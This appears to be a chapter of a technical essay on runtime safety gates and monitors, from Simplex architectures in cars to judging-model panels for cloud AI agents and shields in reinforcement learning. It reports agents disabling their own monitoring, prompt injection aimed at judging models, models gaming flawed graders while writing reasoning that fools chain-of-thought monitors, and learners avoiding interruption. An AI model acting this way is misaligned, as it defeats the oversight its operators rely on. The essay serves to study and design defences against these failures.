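| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane data | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

The driving network could not accept constraints from the monitor, so the team tested those messages in another simulator with a different planner. In 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane, the car completed 29, because the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop. Nobody has tested both kinds of message in one vehicle. All the obstacles stood still, the sensors never failed, and the team assumed that lane detection was correct.

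That last assumption is the weak point, because a lane error does not always cause a crash. Bansal and colleagues argue that the assumption does no harm, since a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway, as it would be if its brakes failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that both lane detection and obstacle detection fail. The lane error alone would cause a crash with probability 0.1, the missed obstacle would cause one with probability 0.9 unless the monitor acted, and the lane error misleads the monitor half the time. By the paper's own formulas, the chance of a crash is 0.91 for the network alone, 0.10 with Perception Simplex and about 0.51 with Synergistic Simplex. They call the extra risk marginal, which is true only if such double failures are rare or a lane error seldom misleads the monitor.

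Simultaneous failures may not be rare enough. "Independent" in the diagram means only that neither function feeds the other, which does not rule out the earlier problem of shared hard situations. In the tested network, both functions use the same camera and LiDAR data, so glare or snow could make both fail at once.

### Shrinking the permitted set and widening it

For Wan and colleagues, the effect of the controller's information on the permitted set of actions matters more than its source. A gate may let the controller remove actions from a certified set, because the remaining actions are still safe. It must not skip a check because the controller reports high confidence, since a controller that always reported high confidence could then bypass the check.

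By this standard, Synergistic Simplex uses lane data in a risky way, because the data expand the set of actions the monitor permits. When lane data place an obstacle in the next lane, the monitor lets the vehicle continue where Perception Simplex would have braked. If the data are wrong, the monitor may permit an unsafe action.

| What the controller supplies | Effect on what the gate permits | Does the guarantee survive a new controller? |
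|---|---|---|
| A plan that the gate checks in full | None, since the check alone decides | Yes |
| A list of actions to avoid | Shrinks it | Yes |
| Lane boundaries used to discount obstacles | Widens it | Only if the new lane detection is also correct |
| A confidence score that waives a check | Widens it without limit | No |

The two papers are therefore compatible, but their guarantees differ. Bansal and colleagues' proof survives a change of obstacle detector as long as lane detection still works. In their test vehicle, one network detects both obstacles and lanes, so retraining it could also change lane detection, which engineers would have to verify again. Wan and colleagues' guarantee would survive that retraining, but their gate could not use the lane data to permit more than it otherwise would unless the data were verified independently.

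The monitor could use the information without giving up the stronger guarantee. It could add the network's obstacles to its own list and never remove any. That could only make it more cautious, though a network that often reported phantom obstacles would cause many needless stops. To discount an obstacle safely, the monitor needs independent evidence about the lanes. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) provides for an "input manager", a trusted component that checks unproven data for consistency and passes on only the data it can validate. In the car, such a component might compare the network's lane boundaries with a stored map and the car's measured position. If they disagreed, it would treat every obstacle as being in the car's own lane. The safety case would then depend on the map, the position measurement and the comparison, so engineers could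 retrain the lane detector as often as they liked.

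## What a separate monitor for an AI agent consists of

The gate in the car can certify a range of accelerations because a short formula predicts where the car will be a tenth of a second later. An AI agent built on a language model reads a request, writes a command for a software tool, reads the result and writes the next command. Engineers can put a monitor, a gate and a fallback around such an agent, but they usually have no formula that predicts what its commands will do.

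He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, describe a typical case. A company rents servers from a cloud provider and has an agent manage their settings. When an application cannot connect to its database, someone asks the agent to fix the problem. The real cause is a routing fault, but the agent decides that a firewall is blocking the connection and writes a change that opens the database to the whole Internet. Ordinary checks let the change through because it is correctly written and the agent's account has permission to alter firewalls.

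| Part | In the car | For the cloud agent | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System acted upon | The car, the road and the wall | The company's servers, data and access rights | An equation for how it responds |
| Sensors | Distance and speed | Commands, written reasoning, the model's internal activity, the resulting settings | A measure of how close the danger is |
| Gate | Compares the predicted state with the safe set | Holds the only credentials that can change settings | A computed safe set |
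| Fallback | Full braking | Refusing, undoing or handing over to a person | A proof that it is safe halfway through a task |
| Power to stop | A direct line to the brakes | Blocking the model or cancelling its credentials | Certainty that everything it started has stopped |

### Why there is no safe set to calculate

In some ways software is easier to monitor than a car. The gate can read the agent's command, and often the current settings, without measurement noise. A program can also calculate some consequences of a change before it takes effect, such as whether the new firewall and routing settings would let an outsider reach the database.

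Other consequences depend on facts that no setting records. In another of He and Yu's examples, an agent trying to free disk space finds a folder called "active" on a backup volume. It takes the name to mean backups still in progress and decides to delete the contents, which are the database's only restore points. The same command would be harmless if the company kept a second copy elsewhere.

The closest equivalent to a safe set here is the set of states from which someone can still repair the damage. If an agent deletes old files, the system stays inside that set as long as another backup exists. Engineers can write down such conditions one at a time, and He and Yu's design requires every proposed change to come with a list of the conditions it must preserve, such as keeping at least one backup. Nobody computes the whole set, because that would require listing every way a company can suffer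 permanent harm.

An agent can also leave the safe set without first approaching its edge. A monitor can track a car as it gets closer to a wall, but an agent that has done only harmless work for an hour can delete the last backup with one command. A filter that intervenes gradually near the limit therefore has no real counterpart for agents, and the gate has to assess each consequential command before it runs.

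### What the monitor can read

| Source | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | What the agent tells the user | It is the agent's own account of its work |
| Tool calls | The exact command about to run | The danger may lie in circumstances the command does not mention |
| Written reasoning | Why the agent chose the command, often before it acts | It can be wrong or incomplete |
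| Internal activations (the numbers the network calculates on the way to its output) | Patterns that a small classifier can learn to associate with, say, deception | The monitor needs access to the model's internals, and retraining can change what the patterns mean |
| Effects in the world | The settings, data and traffic after the command | They appear too late, unless the command runs on a copy first |

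Only the effects in the table resemble the second thermometer in the chemical plant, because the controller produces everything else. Tool calls still reliably show which command will run, whatever the agent intended, provided the gate reads the same text that the cloud provider executes.

The agent's description of the current settings is much less reliable. If the agent misreads them and passes its summary to the monitor, the same error misleads both. To avoid this, He and Yu have a trusted part of the system fetch the settings and give the monitor a read-only copy. The monitor also receives the agent's log of what it saw and why it acted, and can check the log against the copy. Both may still be based on the same out-of-date measurements.

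### What to show a judging model

When the monitor is itself a language model, its designers have to choose what it sees. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had models look for errors in other models' writing and varied the material the judging models saw. In one example, a user had asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and wrongly replied that they did not contain the answer. The reply was fluent and cautious and showed no sign of the mistake, and a judging model that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a price range.

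Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims the model flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. Three models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, so a company that buys a stronger monitor but doesn't show it the current settings is probably wasting its money.

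More material did not always help, though.

| What the judging model saw | Result |
|---|---|
| The most relevant 11% of the source | It kept 98% of the detection rate it had with the full source, but false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer |
| The full source with numbered sentences, and an instruction to cite one for each complaint | False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer |
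| An unrelated document of similar length instead of no source | False alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer |
| A news article plus a correct reference summary, instead of the article alone | The share of correct sentences it flagged rose from 31% to 70% |

The last result is surprising, since the reference summary was correct. Kumar and colleagues think the model treated the reference as the standard and judged true sentences unsupported if the reference omitted them. A reference helped on questions with one right answer. But most cloud problems have several acceptable solutions, so a monitor that has seen one reference solution might reject the others.

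A gate can also send its objections back to the agent, much as Synergistic Simplex sends the position of an obstacle to the driving network. Kumar and colleagues found that this feedback can make responses worse when the judging model is poorly informed. They used 1,080 responses to instructions with checkable requirements, such as length and format. The responses initially met 84 percent of the requirements. After revision on the advice of a model that had seen only the response, they met 70 percent. They met 87 percent after a bare instruction to revise, and 88 percent after advice from a model that had seen the requirements.

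In a smaller test, the judging model was given the user's request without the requirements, and its advice lowered the share by eight percentage points. A monitor that reads the user's request but not the company's security policy also lacks some of the requirements, so it would do better to refuse a change without suggesting a correction.

These experiments used summaries, short answers and arithmetic, so applying the results to agents that change cloud settings is an inference. The team tested 81 predictions it had committed to in advance. Of these, 50 went in the predicted direction but only 32 met their numerical target, so the measured effects deserve more trust than the theory behind them. The central finding should still carry over, because a monitor cannot detect a conflict with information it never receives.

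### A gate made of rules

For the firewall change, engineers can give a rule-based gate a single rule that no database may accept connections from the whole Internet. When the agent submits its change, the gate checks the range of addresses and refuses the change because the range includes every address. It refuses every time, so the agent gains nothing by asking again, and engineers can check the rule by reading it.

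Such a rule covers only the cases someone thought of. A gate that blocks changes opening the database to every Internet address would still allow a change that opened it to half of them. Engineers can tighten that rule, but the backup folder is a harder case. They can require a volume to have a "backed up" label before anyone deletes from it, but that rule cannot be used to check whether the label is still true or what the people who named the folder meant by "active".

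### A gate that consults a panel of models

He and Yu keep fixed rules as the first check and add language models for what the rules cannot cover. A proposed change goes through six steps.

1. The agent writes down the change and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. It attaches a log of what it observed, which tools it used and why it chose this change.
2. A program rates the possible consequences on a scale from 0 to 1.
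3. Depending on the rating, it selects two, four or seven judging models. They come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator.
4. Each model works in a sealed compartment with a read-only copy of the relevant settings. It can reach its language model through a filtered connection and nothing else. It votes, and the system destroys the compartment.
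5. The program adds up the approvals, weighting each by the model's past reliability and its confidence on this proposal. The total must reach a threshold that rises with the rating. Some roles can veto the change.
6. The gate checks the signatures on the votes, repeats the selection to make sure nobody substituted other models, and confirms that the relevant settings have not changed since the vote. Then it makes the change, using credentials that neither the agent nor the panel holds.

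The rating in step 2 takes the place of a distance to the edge of the safe set. He and Yu define it as

*R* = 1 − (1 − *R*<sub>base</sub>)(1 − *ηU*), where *R*<sub>base</sub> = max(*B* × *P*, *γI*, *λD*).

*B* is the share of the infrastructure the change affects, *P* the level of privilege it needs, *I* how irreversible it is and *D* how sensitive the data are. *U* measures missing or outdated information, and the Greek letters are constants between 0 and 1 that the company sets.

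As an invented example, suppose the firewall change scores 0.1 for *B*, 0.6 for *P*, 0.5 for *I* and 0.9 for *D*. With *γ* and *λ* at 1, the largest of the three terms is 0.9. If *U* is 0.5 and *η* is 0.4, the rating is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, and the change goes to a large panel. An average would have let the small number of affected servers offset the sensitivity of the data. These inputs are judgements, unlike the car's safe set, which follows from the laws of motion. If someone had scored *D* at 0.1, the rating would have been 0.60, and a smaller panel might have decided.

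He and Yu tested the design on invented scenarios involving databases, access rights and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. They calibrated it on 100 scenarios and reported results for 370 others with a clear right answer, running each one five times.

| Gate | Unsafe changes approved (missed hazards) | Safe changes refused (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules alone | 34.7% | 2.1% |
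| The agent checks its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel made up of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The full design | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The median delay was 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones, which is acceptable for a firewall setting. The 0.3 percent is about two approvals in 600 trials.

The comparison with the one-model panel probably exaggerates the value of variety. That panel used only a compact, fast model, while the full design could also use two frontier models, which made its members stronger as well as more varied. He and Yu tested variety more directly by removing only the variety requirements, which raised unsafe approvals to 6.9 percent. Variety still matters a great deal by that measure, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. The roles mattered too, since with generic roles the panel approved 14.8 percent of the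 unsafe changes and refused 15.1 percent of the safe ones.

The scenarios came from templates, and He and Yu decided which ones were unsafe. Real changes would include situations that no template covers, so 0.3 percent is more likely to be a favourable figure than a typical one. He and Yu did not test human reviewers on the same cases.

In practice, most refusals would be false alarms. If one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, the full design refuses about 31 safe changes for each unsafe one it stops. Someone has to review those refusals, or the agent has to rework safe changes.

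He and Yu prove that no change can take effect without a valid approval, as long as every change must pass through the gate and the signing keys stay secret. This is the no-bypass condition in another form. They do not claim that the panel is always right. Each verdict has some chance of error, so the gate should limit how often an agent can resubmit. If the errors were independent, an agent that submitted 20 versions of an unsafe change would get at least one through about 6 percent of the time.

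The panel also has to read material that outsiders may have influenced, such as error messages. An outsider could plant a sentence there that tells the judging models to approve the change. Separating data from instructions and mixing model families make this attack harder, but He and Yu accept that these measures do not rule it out.

### Stopping halfway through a task

He and Yu's fallback is to leave the settings unchanged. That is often the best choice for a single change, but the application in the example stays offline. During an attack, refusing to close a firewall could be the more dangerous option.

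An agent that stops partway through a multi-step task may leave the system worse than it was at the start. Suppose an agent has to replace a database password that several applications use, and the database can accept two passwords at once.

| The agent stops after | Condition of the system | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the settings | The old password works everywhere | Do nothing |
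| Adding the new password | Both passwords work | Do nothing, or remove the new one |
| Updating half the applications | Both passwords work | Do nothing until a person can finish |
| Deleting the old password too early | Half the applications can no longer log in to the database | Restore the old password at once |

The system can stay as it is after any of the first three steps, like a stopped car, but after the fourth, someone or something has to act at once. This difference comes from the order of the steps, so engineers can make fallbacks safer by requiring agents to go through states the system can stay in. A gate can enforce part of this by blocking deletion of the old password while any application still uses it.

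Black-box Simplex suggests a further precaution. The agent could submit its recovery steps with the plan, and the gate could try them on a copy of the system before allowing the first change. Steps that work on the copy could still fail on the live system, because it may have changed by the time anyone needs them.

Some effects cannot be undone. Closing the firewall again keeps out new visitors but does not retrieve data that someone has already copied. Sending an email or deleting a file with no backup is also irreversible. The gate has to correctly allow or block such actions before they run, and asking a person may be the only reasonable fallback.

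### The power to stop an agent

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a developer documentation page, describes a monitor in commercial use that reads a model's reasoning and actions while the agent works, without checking each action first. If the monitor finds a possible problem, it can stop the agent by blocking the conversation, but the action may already be complete. OpenAI warns that a stop does not undo anything and that there is no general way to resume. It advises customers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

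Such a late override helps more when the harm builds up slowly. If an agent is copying 100 gigabytes of customer records to the wrong place at one gigabyte a minute, stopping it after five minutes prevents 95 percent of the leak. But if the agent deletes the only backup with one command, the backup is already gone when the monitor stops it five seconds later.

The customer's choice of connection also determines whether the monitor has any authority. OpenAI can automatically block the conversation for some kinds of request but can only send an alert for others, which makes the monitor passive in those cases. The monitoring system doesn't cover one older kind of connection. A company could move an agent from one connection to another for ordinary technical reasons and lose automatic blocking without noticing.

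Blocking the model stops it from writing new commands, but a program that the agent has already started may keep running. OpenAI cautions that a recorded block does not confirm that execution has stopped, and it tells customers that they themselves need to stop sending out the agent's remaining actions. The chemical plant's stuck valve poses the same problem. Cancelling the agent's credentials at the cloud provider can also halt programs that depend on them.

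OpenAI has used a monitor of this type on its own coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months the monitor covered tens of millions of work sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many from deliberate tests. That is around seven a day, few enough for people to read properly. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, which is encouraging, but it is little evidence about problems that both the employees and the monitor missed.

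### Who may change the monitor

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. An agent must therefore not have permission to change its monitor. Instructing the agent to leave the monitor alone is not enough, because the agent has to interpret that instruction, and the monitor exists partly to check the agent's interpretations.

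Separating the monitor is hard when the agent manages cloud settings, because the monitor is usually software in the same cloud. The agent can defeat the monitor without access to its program if it can edit the list of who has access, the code that connects the monitor, the logs the monitor reads, or the address that receives its alerts. All of these have to be in a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot access. If the agent's job includes managing access rights, the cloud provider also has to enforce a limit that no one inside the agent's account can remove.

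HSE distinguishes between remote sessions that can observe a plant, operate it or change its software, and this distinction fits agents well. The monitor needs permission to observe. The agent needs permission to observe and to propose operations, which the gate carries out. Only people should be able to change the monitor or the gate, using accounts that no agent shares. He and Yu also deny the judging models write access, so an attacker who takes over one of them gains only its vote.

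People need a way around the gate when the judging models are offline or a change is urgent. He and Yu recommend an emergency route that requires strong proof of identity, limits how often anyone can use it, and records each use for later review. The gate would be ineffective against an agent that could use this route.

### Supplying the missing model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems the kind of quantitative guarantee that engineers can give for the car. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, and this result holds if the world model is right. For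 the car, the three parts correspond to the equations of motion, the allowed set and the proof that braking works. The proposal also includes run-time monitoring and a backup.

For the cloud agent, the specification might be that the chance of outsiders reading customer data stays below one in 10,000 per year. The world model would have to cover the network, the software on it, the people with access and likely attackers. The guarantee applies to the agent together with the components around it, so it could rely largely on a gate and would not require proving anything about the language model's internals.

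Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this effort is justified because testers can miss a failure and a system might recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways past its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that a better theory of structures has since brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

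The bridge comparison is good evidence that theory can achieve what trial and error cannot, but it does not show that a comparable theory is available for AI agents. Critics object that no adequate world model exists. Under the framework's own definition, the model should cover all future effects that matter to the specification. Loads on a bridge are few and measurable, but an agent that can write to anyone and run any program affects people, markets and other software, and nobody can write equations for all of those. Zheng and colleagues, who favour explicit world models for vehicles and robots, acknowledge that the link between observations and the model's concepts is often incomplete in open surroundings.

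Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can be inexact if it errs on the side of caution, allowing for more outcomes than can really happen, and that the verifier can work with many possible models instead of one. Both help, but caution restricts the agent, as it did the car on a possibly wet road, and a model that covered everything an unrestricted agent might cause could rule out almost every action. Run-time monitoring can catch a wrong model when observations stop matching its predictions, but this doesn't help if the first mismatch is the accident itself.

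The objection is therefore strong for a general-purpose agent but much weaker for a narrow one. A program can model which computers can reach a database, but no verifier can determine whether anyone will need the files in a folder next year, because that depends on people.

The main attempt to put the proposal into practice has moved in that narrower direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, started a programme under Dalrymple to show that AI could run critical systems behind a mathematically verified "gatekeeper". ARIA explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so it would expand its tools for modelling and proof instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use them. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has cancelled the part of the programme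 that was to develop a general-purpose workflow.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million has moved from training AI models to the tools. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before. The plan still includes run-time monitoring, to check whether observations agree with the mathematical model. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine.

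The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is starting with cybersecurity. Ammann chose that field partly because it is urgent. It also suits the method, because a programming language defines what a program does far more completely than any equation describes a company.

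## Training a controller with its safeguard in the loop

A company that puts a gate around its cloud agent soon has a record of every command the gate refused. A natural next step is to train the agent on that record to stop proposing such commands. This gives up training separation in the hope of a better controller. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the training data records and on whether the controller can satisfy the monitor without behaving any better.

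### What a shield teaches

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. A car trained this way would have to crash to learn to avoid crashing. A shield is an override that also works during training, so the car can learn without crashing.

Some shields act before the controller chooses, by removing dangerous actions from its options. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of each action in each state once, before training starts. In one test, where agents had to avoid slipping into lava, shielded agents earned high rewards early and broke the safety rule only a few times. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training. But a shielded controller learns nothing about the actions it never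 tries. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that this can make controllers too cautious, and suggests lifting the shield gradually as the controller becomes safer.

Other shields let the controller choose an action and replace it if it is unsafe. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most of these shields intervene only when the controller is about to do something unsafe, and that the replacement may be safe but perform poorly. Replacing actions also complicates what the training should record. If a car near a wall chooses to accelerate and the shield brakes instead, the car stops safely and earns its reward, and the designers have to decide which action the training should credit.

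| What the training records | What the controller can learn |
|---|---|
| Accelerating, with the good result | Accelerating near a wall ends well |
| Accelerating, with a penalty | Accelerating here is costly |
| Braking, with the good result | Braking here ends well, but nothing about accelerating |
| Braking with its real result, and accelerating with a penalty or a simulated result | How the two compare |

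The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the part of the program that estimates how good each action is, on the executed action and not only the proposed one. Otherwise, when the controller proposes accelerating and the safeguard brakes instead, the critic's estimate for accelerating is based on the results of braking.

### Taking the override away

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers to compare several of these choices. The controllers had to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft. The team trained ten controllers per set-up, each from a different random seed, and tested them with the override on and off. The table covers two-dimensional docking with an override that switches to the fallback at the edge of a safe set calculated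 in advance.

| How the controller trained | Docked, override on | Docked, override off | Share of steps over the speed limits, override off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 51% |
| No override, penalty for speeding | 67% | 68% | 0.2% |
| Override, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Override, penalty for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |
| Override, only the executed action recorded | 0% | 0% | Nearly 100% |

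Controllers trained with an override and no penalty docked almost as often without the override, but they were speeding two-thirds of the time because speeding had no consequences during training. Counting only successful dockings will not reveal this dependence on the override.

When the override instead simulated the fallback, controllers clearly depended on it. Those trained without a penalty docked in 92 percent of tests with the override on and 34 percent with it off. With a penalty, the rates were 73 percent and 46 percent, and in three-dimensional docking the penalty removed the gap. On the pendulum, one group of controllers that had learned only from executed actions lasted all 200 steps with the override and about 65 without it.

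Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers sometimes come to depend on the safeguard they train with, partly by chance, and less often when interventions carry a penalty. The most reliable method was to penalise violations and use no override, but that lets the controller break the limits while it learns, which is usually acceptable only in a simulator. Controllers also learned better with overrides that switch at the last moment than with continuous filters, probably because last-moment overrides left them more room to explore.

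These tasks are small simulations, each with one penalty size. A more recent paper, *Learning When to Act* (2026), still gives a reason to keep the override in training. It trains controllers that also choose how long to wait between commands, which saves communication. Training without the override and its penalty cut the average wait on one balancing task from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds, and the system strayed further from its target. The experiment removed both together, so the results don't show which one mattered.

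In that design the override stays on after training, and the controller is meant to use it. That can be reasonable, but the safety case then has to count all of the controller's failures. In Littlewood and Rushby's bound, a controller that speeds on 67 percent of steps has a far higher failure rate *F* than one that speeds on 0.2 percent, so its monitor has to be correspondingly better.

### Learning from each override

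The original Simplex design treats the controller as a black box, and after an override the fallback keeps control until someone switches back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) instead uses overrides to retrain the controller, which is a neural network. While the fallback is driving, the network continues to propose commands, which are simulated one step ahead but not carried out. Any command that would have taken the system out of the safe set is recorded for training with a large penalty. The gate returns control to the retrained network when it is safe to do so.

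They tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among obstacles. Out of 10,000 runs, the fallback took over in 456, which produced about 71,000 updates to the network. They then tested the network by itself from 1,000 starting points.

| | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a command that left the safe set | 100 | 79 | 8 |
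| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates improved the network more than three million further steps of ordinary training did, presumably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover met. In a second test, on a simulated insulin pump with a deliberately under-trained controller, the fallback stepped in during 250 of the first 400 runs and none of the remaining 9,600.

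The same paper compares penalising the controller's unsafe proposal with recording the safe replacement. Pendulum controllers that learned from replacements made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 tests, typically within about 15 steps, while those that learned from penalties made none. The penalties may not account for the whole difference, because the penalised version also ended each training run at the first unsafe proposal. Hamilton and colleagues found that recording the replacement did no harm on the pendulum with a different learning method. Penalising the proposal is still the safer default, since it worked in more of the tests.

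A gate like the rover's checks where a command leads, so it would catch the same unsafe commands from any controller, including a retrained one. But retraining can make errors in the gate's model matter more. Suppose the model in the car's gate is set for braking at 8 m/s², but the brakes manage only 7. At 50 metres from the wall, the gate allows speeds up to 28.3 m/s, but the car can stop in time only from 26.5 m/s or less. An ordinary driver would rarely be going between those two speeds that close to the wall, but a controller rewarded for speed and penalised only for overrides will learn to do so.

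A shield can also learn from the controller's experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield as it collects data, which is useful when there is no model of the environment beforehand. The controller then has to take some risk by exploring beyond what the shield allows, or the shield will never get data about the states it blocks off. This also makes the shield less isolated from the controller, because the controller's choices determine the data the shield learns from.

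### Overrides that should teach nothing

The rover avoids overrides by driving better, but other controllers may learn worse ways to avoid them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, staff shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions, it may stay inside and neglect the outdoor work. A more capable robot might learn to disable the off switch.

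"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as part of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if the behaviour it learns approaches what would be best if nobody interrupted it again, however often people have interrupted it before.

Whether an agent has this property depends on a small detail of how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

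Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa: *r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*<sub>next</sub>)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state and *γ* is a discount on future rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the new state, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes there, *a*<sub>next</sub>, even if an override forced it.

Suppose that, once the robot is outside, fetching a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0, with *γ* at 0.9 and no reward for the walk. Q-learning assigns going outside a value of 0.9, whether or not staff then stop the robot. Sarsa assigns it 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet days, when staff stop the robot, for an average of 0.45 if half the days are wet. If sorting boxes is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in. Replacing the forced action in Sarsa's update with one drawn from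 the robot's own policy fixes this.

Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn about one way of behaving while following another, while Sarsa is "on-policy", meaning it learns about whatever the agent is doing. Hamilton and colleagues saw dependence on the override more often in their on-policy controllers, which fits the theory, but the evidence is thin because their off-policy controllers hardly ever learned to dock.

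The guarantee holds only if the override sometimes fails to take effect, with a probability that shrinks over time. If staff stopped the robot every time it went out, it would never learn what fetching a box is worth. In one of the paper's schedules, the probability of failure on the *n*th visit to a state is *c*/√*n*. With *c* at 1, the override still fails 10 percent of the time on the hundredth visit and 1 percent on the ten-thousandth. A smaller *c* makes the override more reliable but slows the learning. An override that can fail this way is tolerable for keeping a robot out of the rain but unacceptable for a chemical reactor.

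The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the task's reward is correct and that the number of states is finite, with each state reachable from every other, so no mistake is permanent. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker version of the result to an idealised agent in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate. They leave open whether the result can be extended easily to policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating values. Developers commonly train language models with such methods.

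A designer therefore has to decide which overrides the controller should learn from. Penalising it for steering at a wall makes sense, but training should leave out any stop made for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

### Rewarding a model for satisfying its monitor

The rover's network can change the gate's verdict only by changing its command. If a monitor reads a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, the model can change the monitor's verdict by writing different reasoning and still give the same answer. Bowen Baker and colleagues drew attention to this danger in 2025, with experiments on coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

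In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) built a similar coding task and two other tasks. Each of the three had a flaw in its automatic marking.

| Task | Flaw in the marking | How the team detected cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program | The model could see both of the tests that counted | A third test, hidden from the model and left out of the reward |
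| Solve a hard maths problem | Any negative number counted as correct | Comparison with the right answer |
| Translate a theorem into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs | Any statement with valid syntax passed, even a trivial one | A judging model compared the meanings |

The trained models were small, with seven billion parameters. The monitor, a model of similar size, read the question and the reasoning, and the reward was higher when the monitor found no sign of cheating.

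On the coding task, this reduced cheating at first, for about 400 of the 1,500 training steps. The model then learned to write reasoning that satisfied the monitor, and went back to cheating. On the other two tasks, the monitor's reward slowed the growth of cheating but did not stop it, and the monitor became less accurate than without that reward. In the maths task, a typical answer had plausible reasoning with correct intermediate steps, followed by a negative number.

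Adding the monitor's reward also made the reasoning look more thorough. A separate judging model rated how completely the reasoning explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. With the reward, the average rose from 0.8 to 1.7 on the coding task and from 2.1 to 3.3 in maths. Reasoning that appears thorough is therefore poor evidence that a monitor can rely on it.

Training a controller on its monitor's verdicts can improve the controller, at least for a while, but it makes those verdicts less reliable evidence of what the controller does. This loss of reliability can be hard to notice, because alarms become less frequent whether the controller has stopped cheating or has learned to hide it.

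### Misleading reasoning without any pressure

Keeping the monitor out of training does not guarantee honest reasoning. Anwar and colleagues found that reasoning in the maths and Lean tasks became misleading even when the reward came only from the flawed marking.

Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied this effect separately in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained pairs of models on the same questions, one with a reward that matched the instructions and one with a reward that contradicted them. For example, a prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models trained with the contradictory reward went against the instructions 87 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the others. A monitor reading their reasoning flagged only 18 percent of those cases on average. Some models reasoned mainly about staying within the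 word limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long.

In these tests the monitor did not read the answers. A program that counted words would have caught every long answer, which is another reason to check effects as well as explanations. But counting words would not help with cheating that nobody had anticipated.

Yan and Hewitt also propose a remedy in which a language model studies a range of answers and the rewards they earned, then describes what the reward seems to favour. They add that description to the prompts during training. This raised their two measures of monitorability by 24 and 42 percentage points on average, and some of the reasoning stated the cheating openly, with lines such as "We need to produce buggy solution." The method makes the cheating visible, but someone still has to correct the reward.

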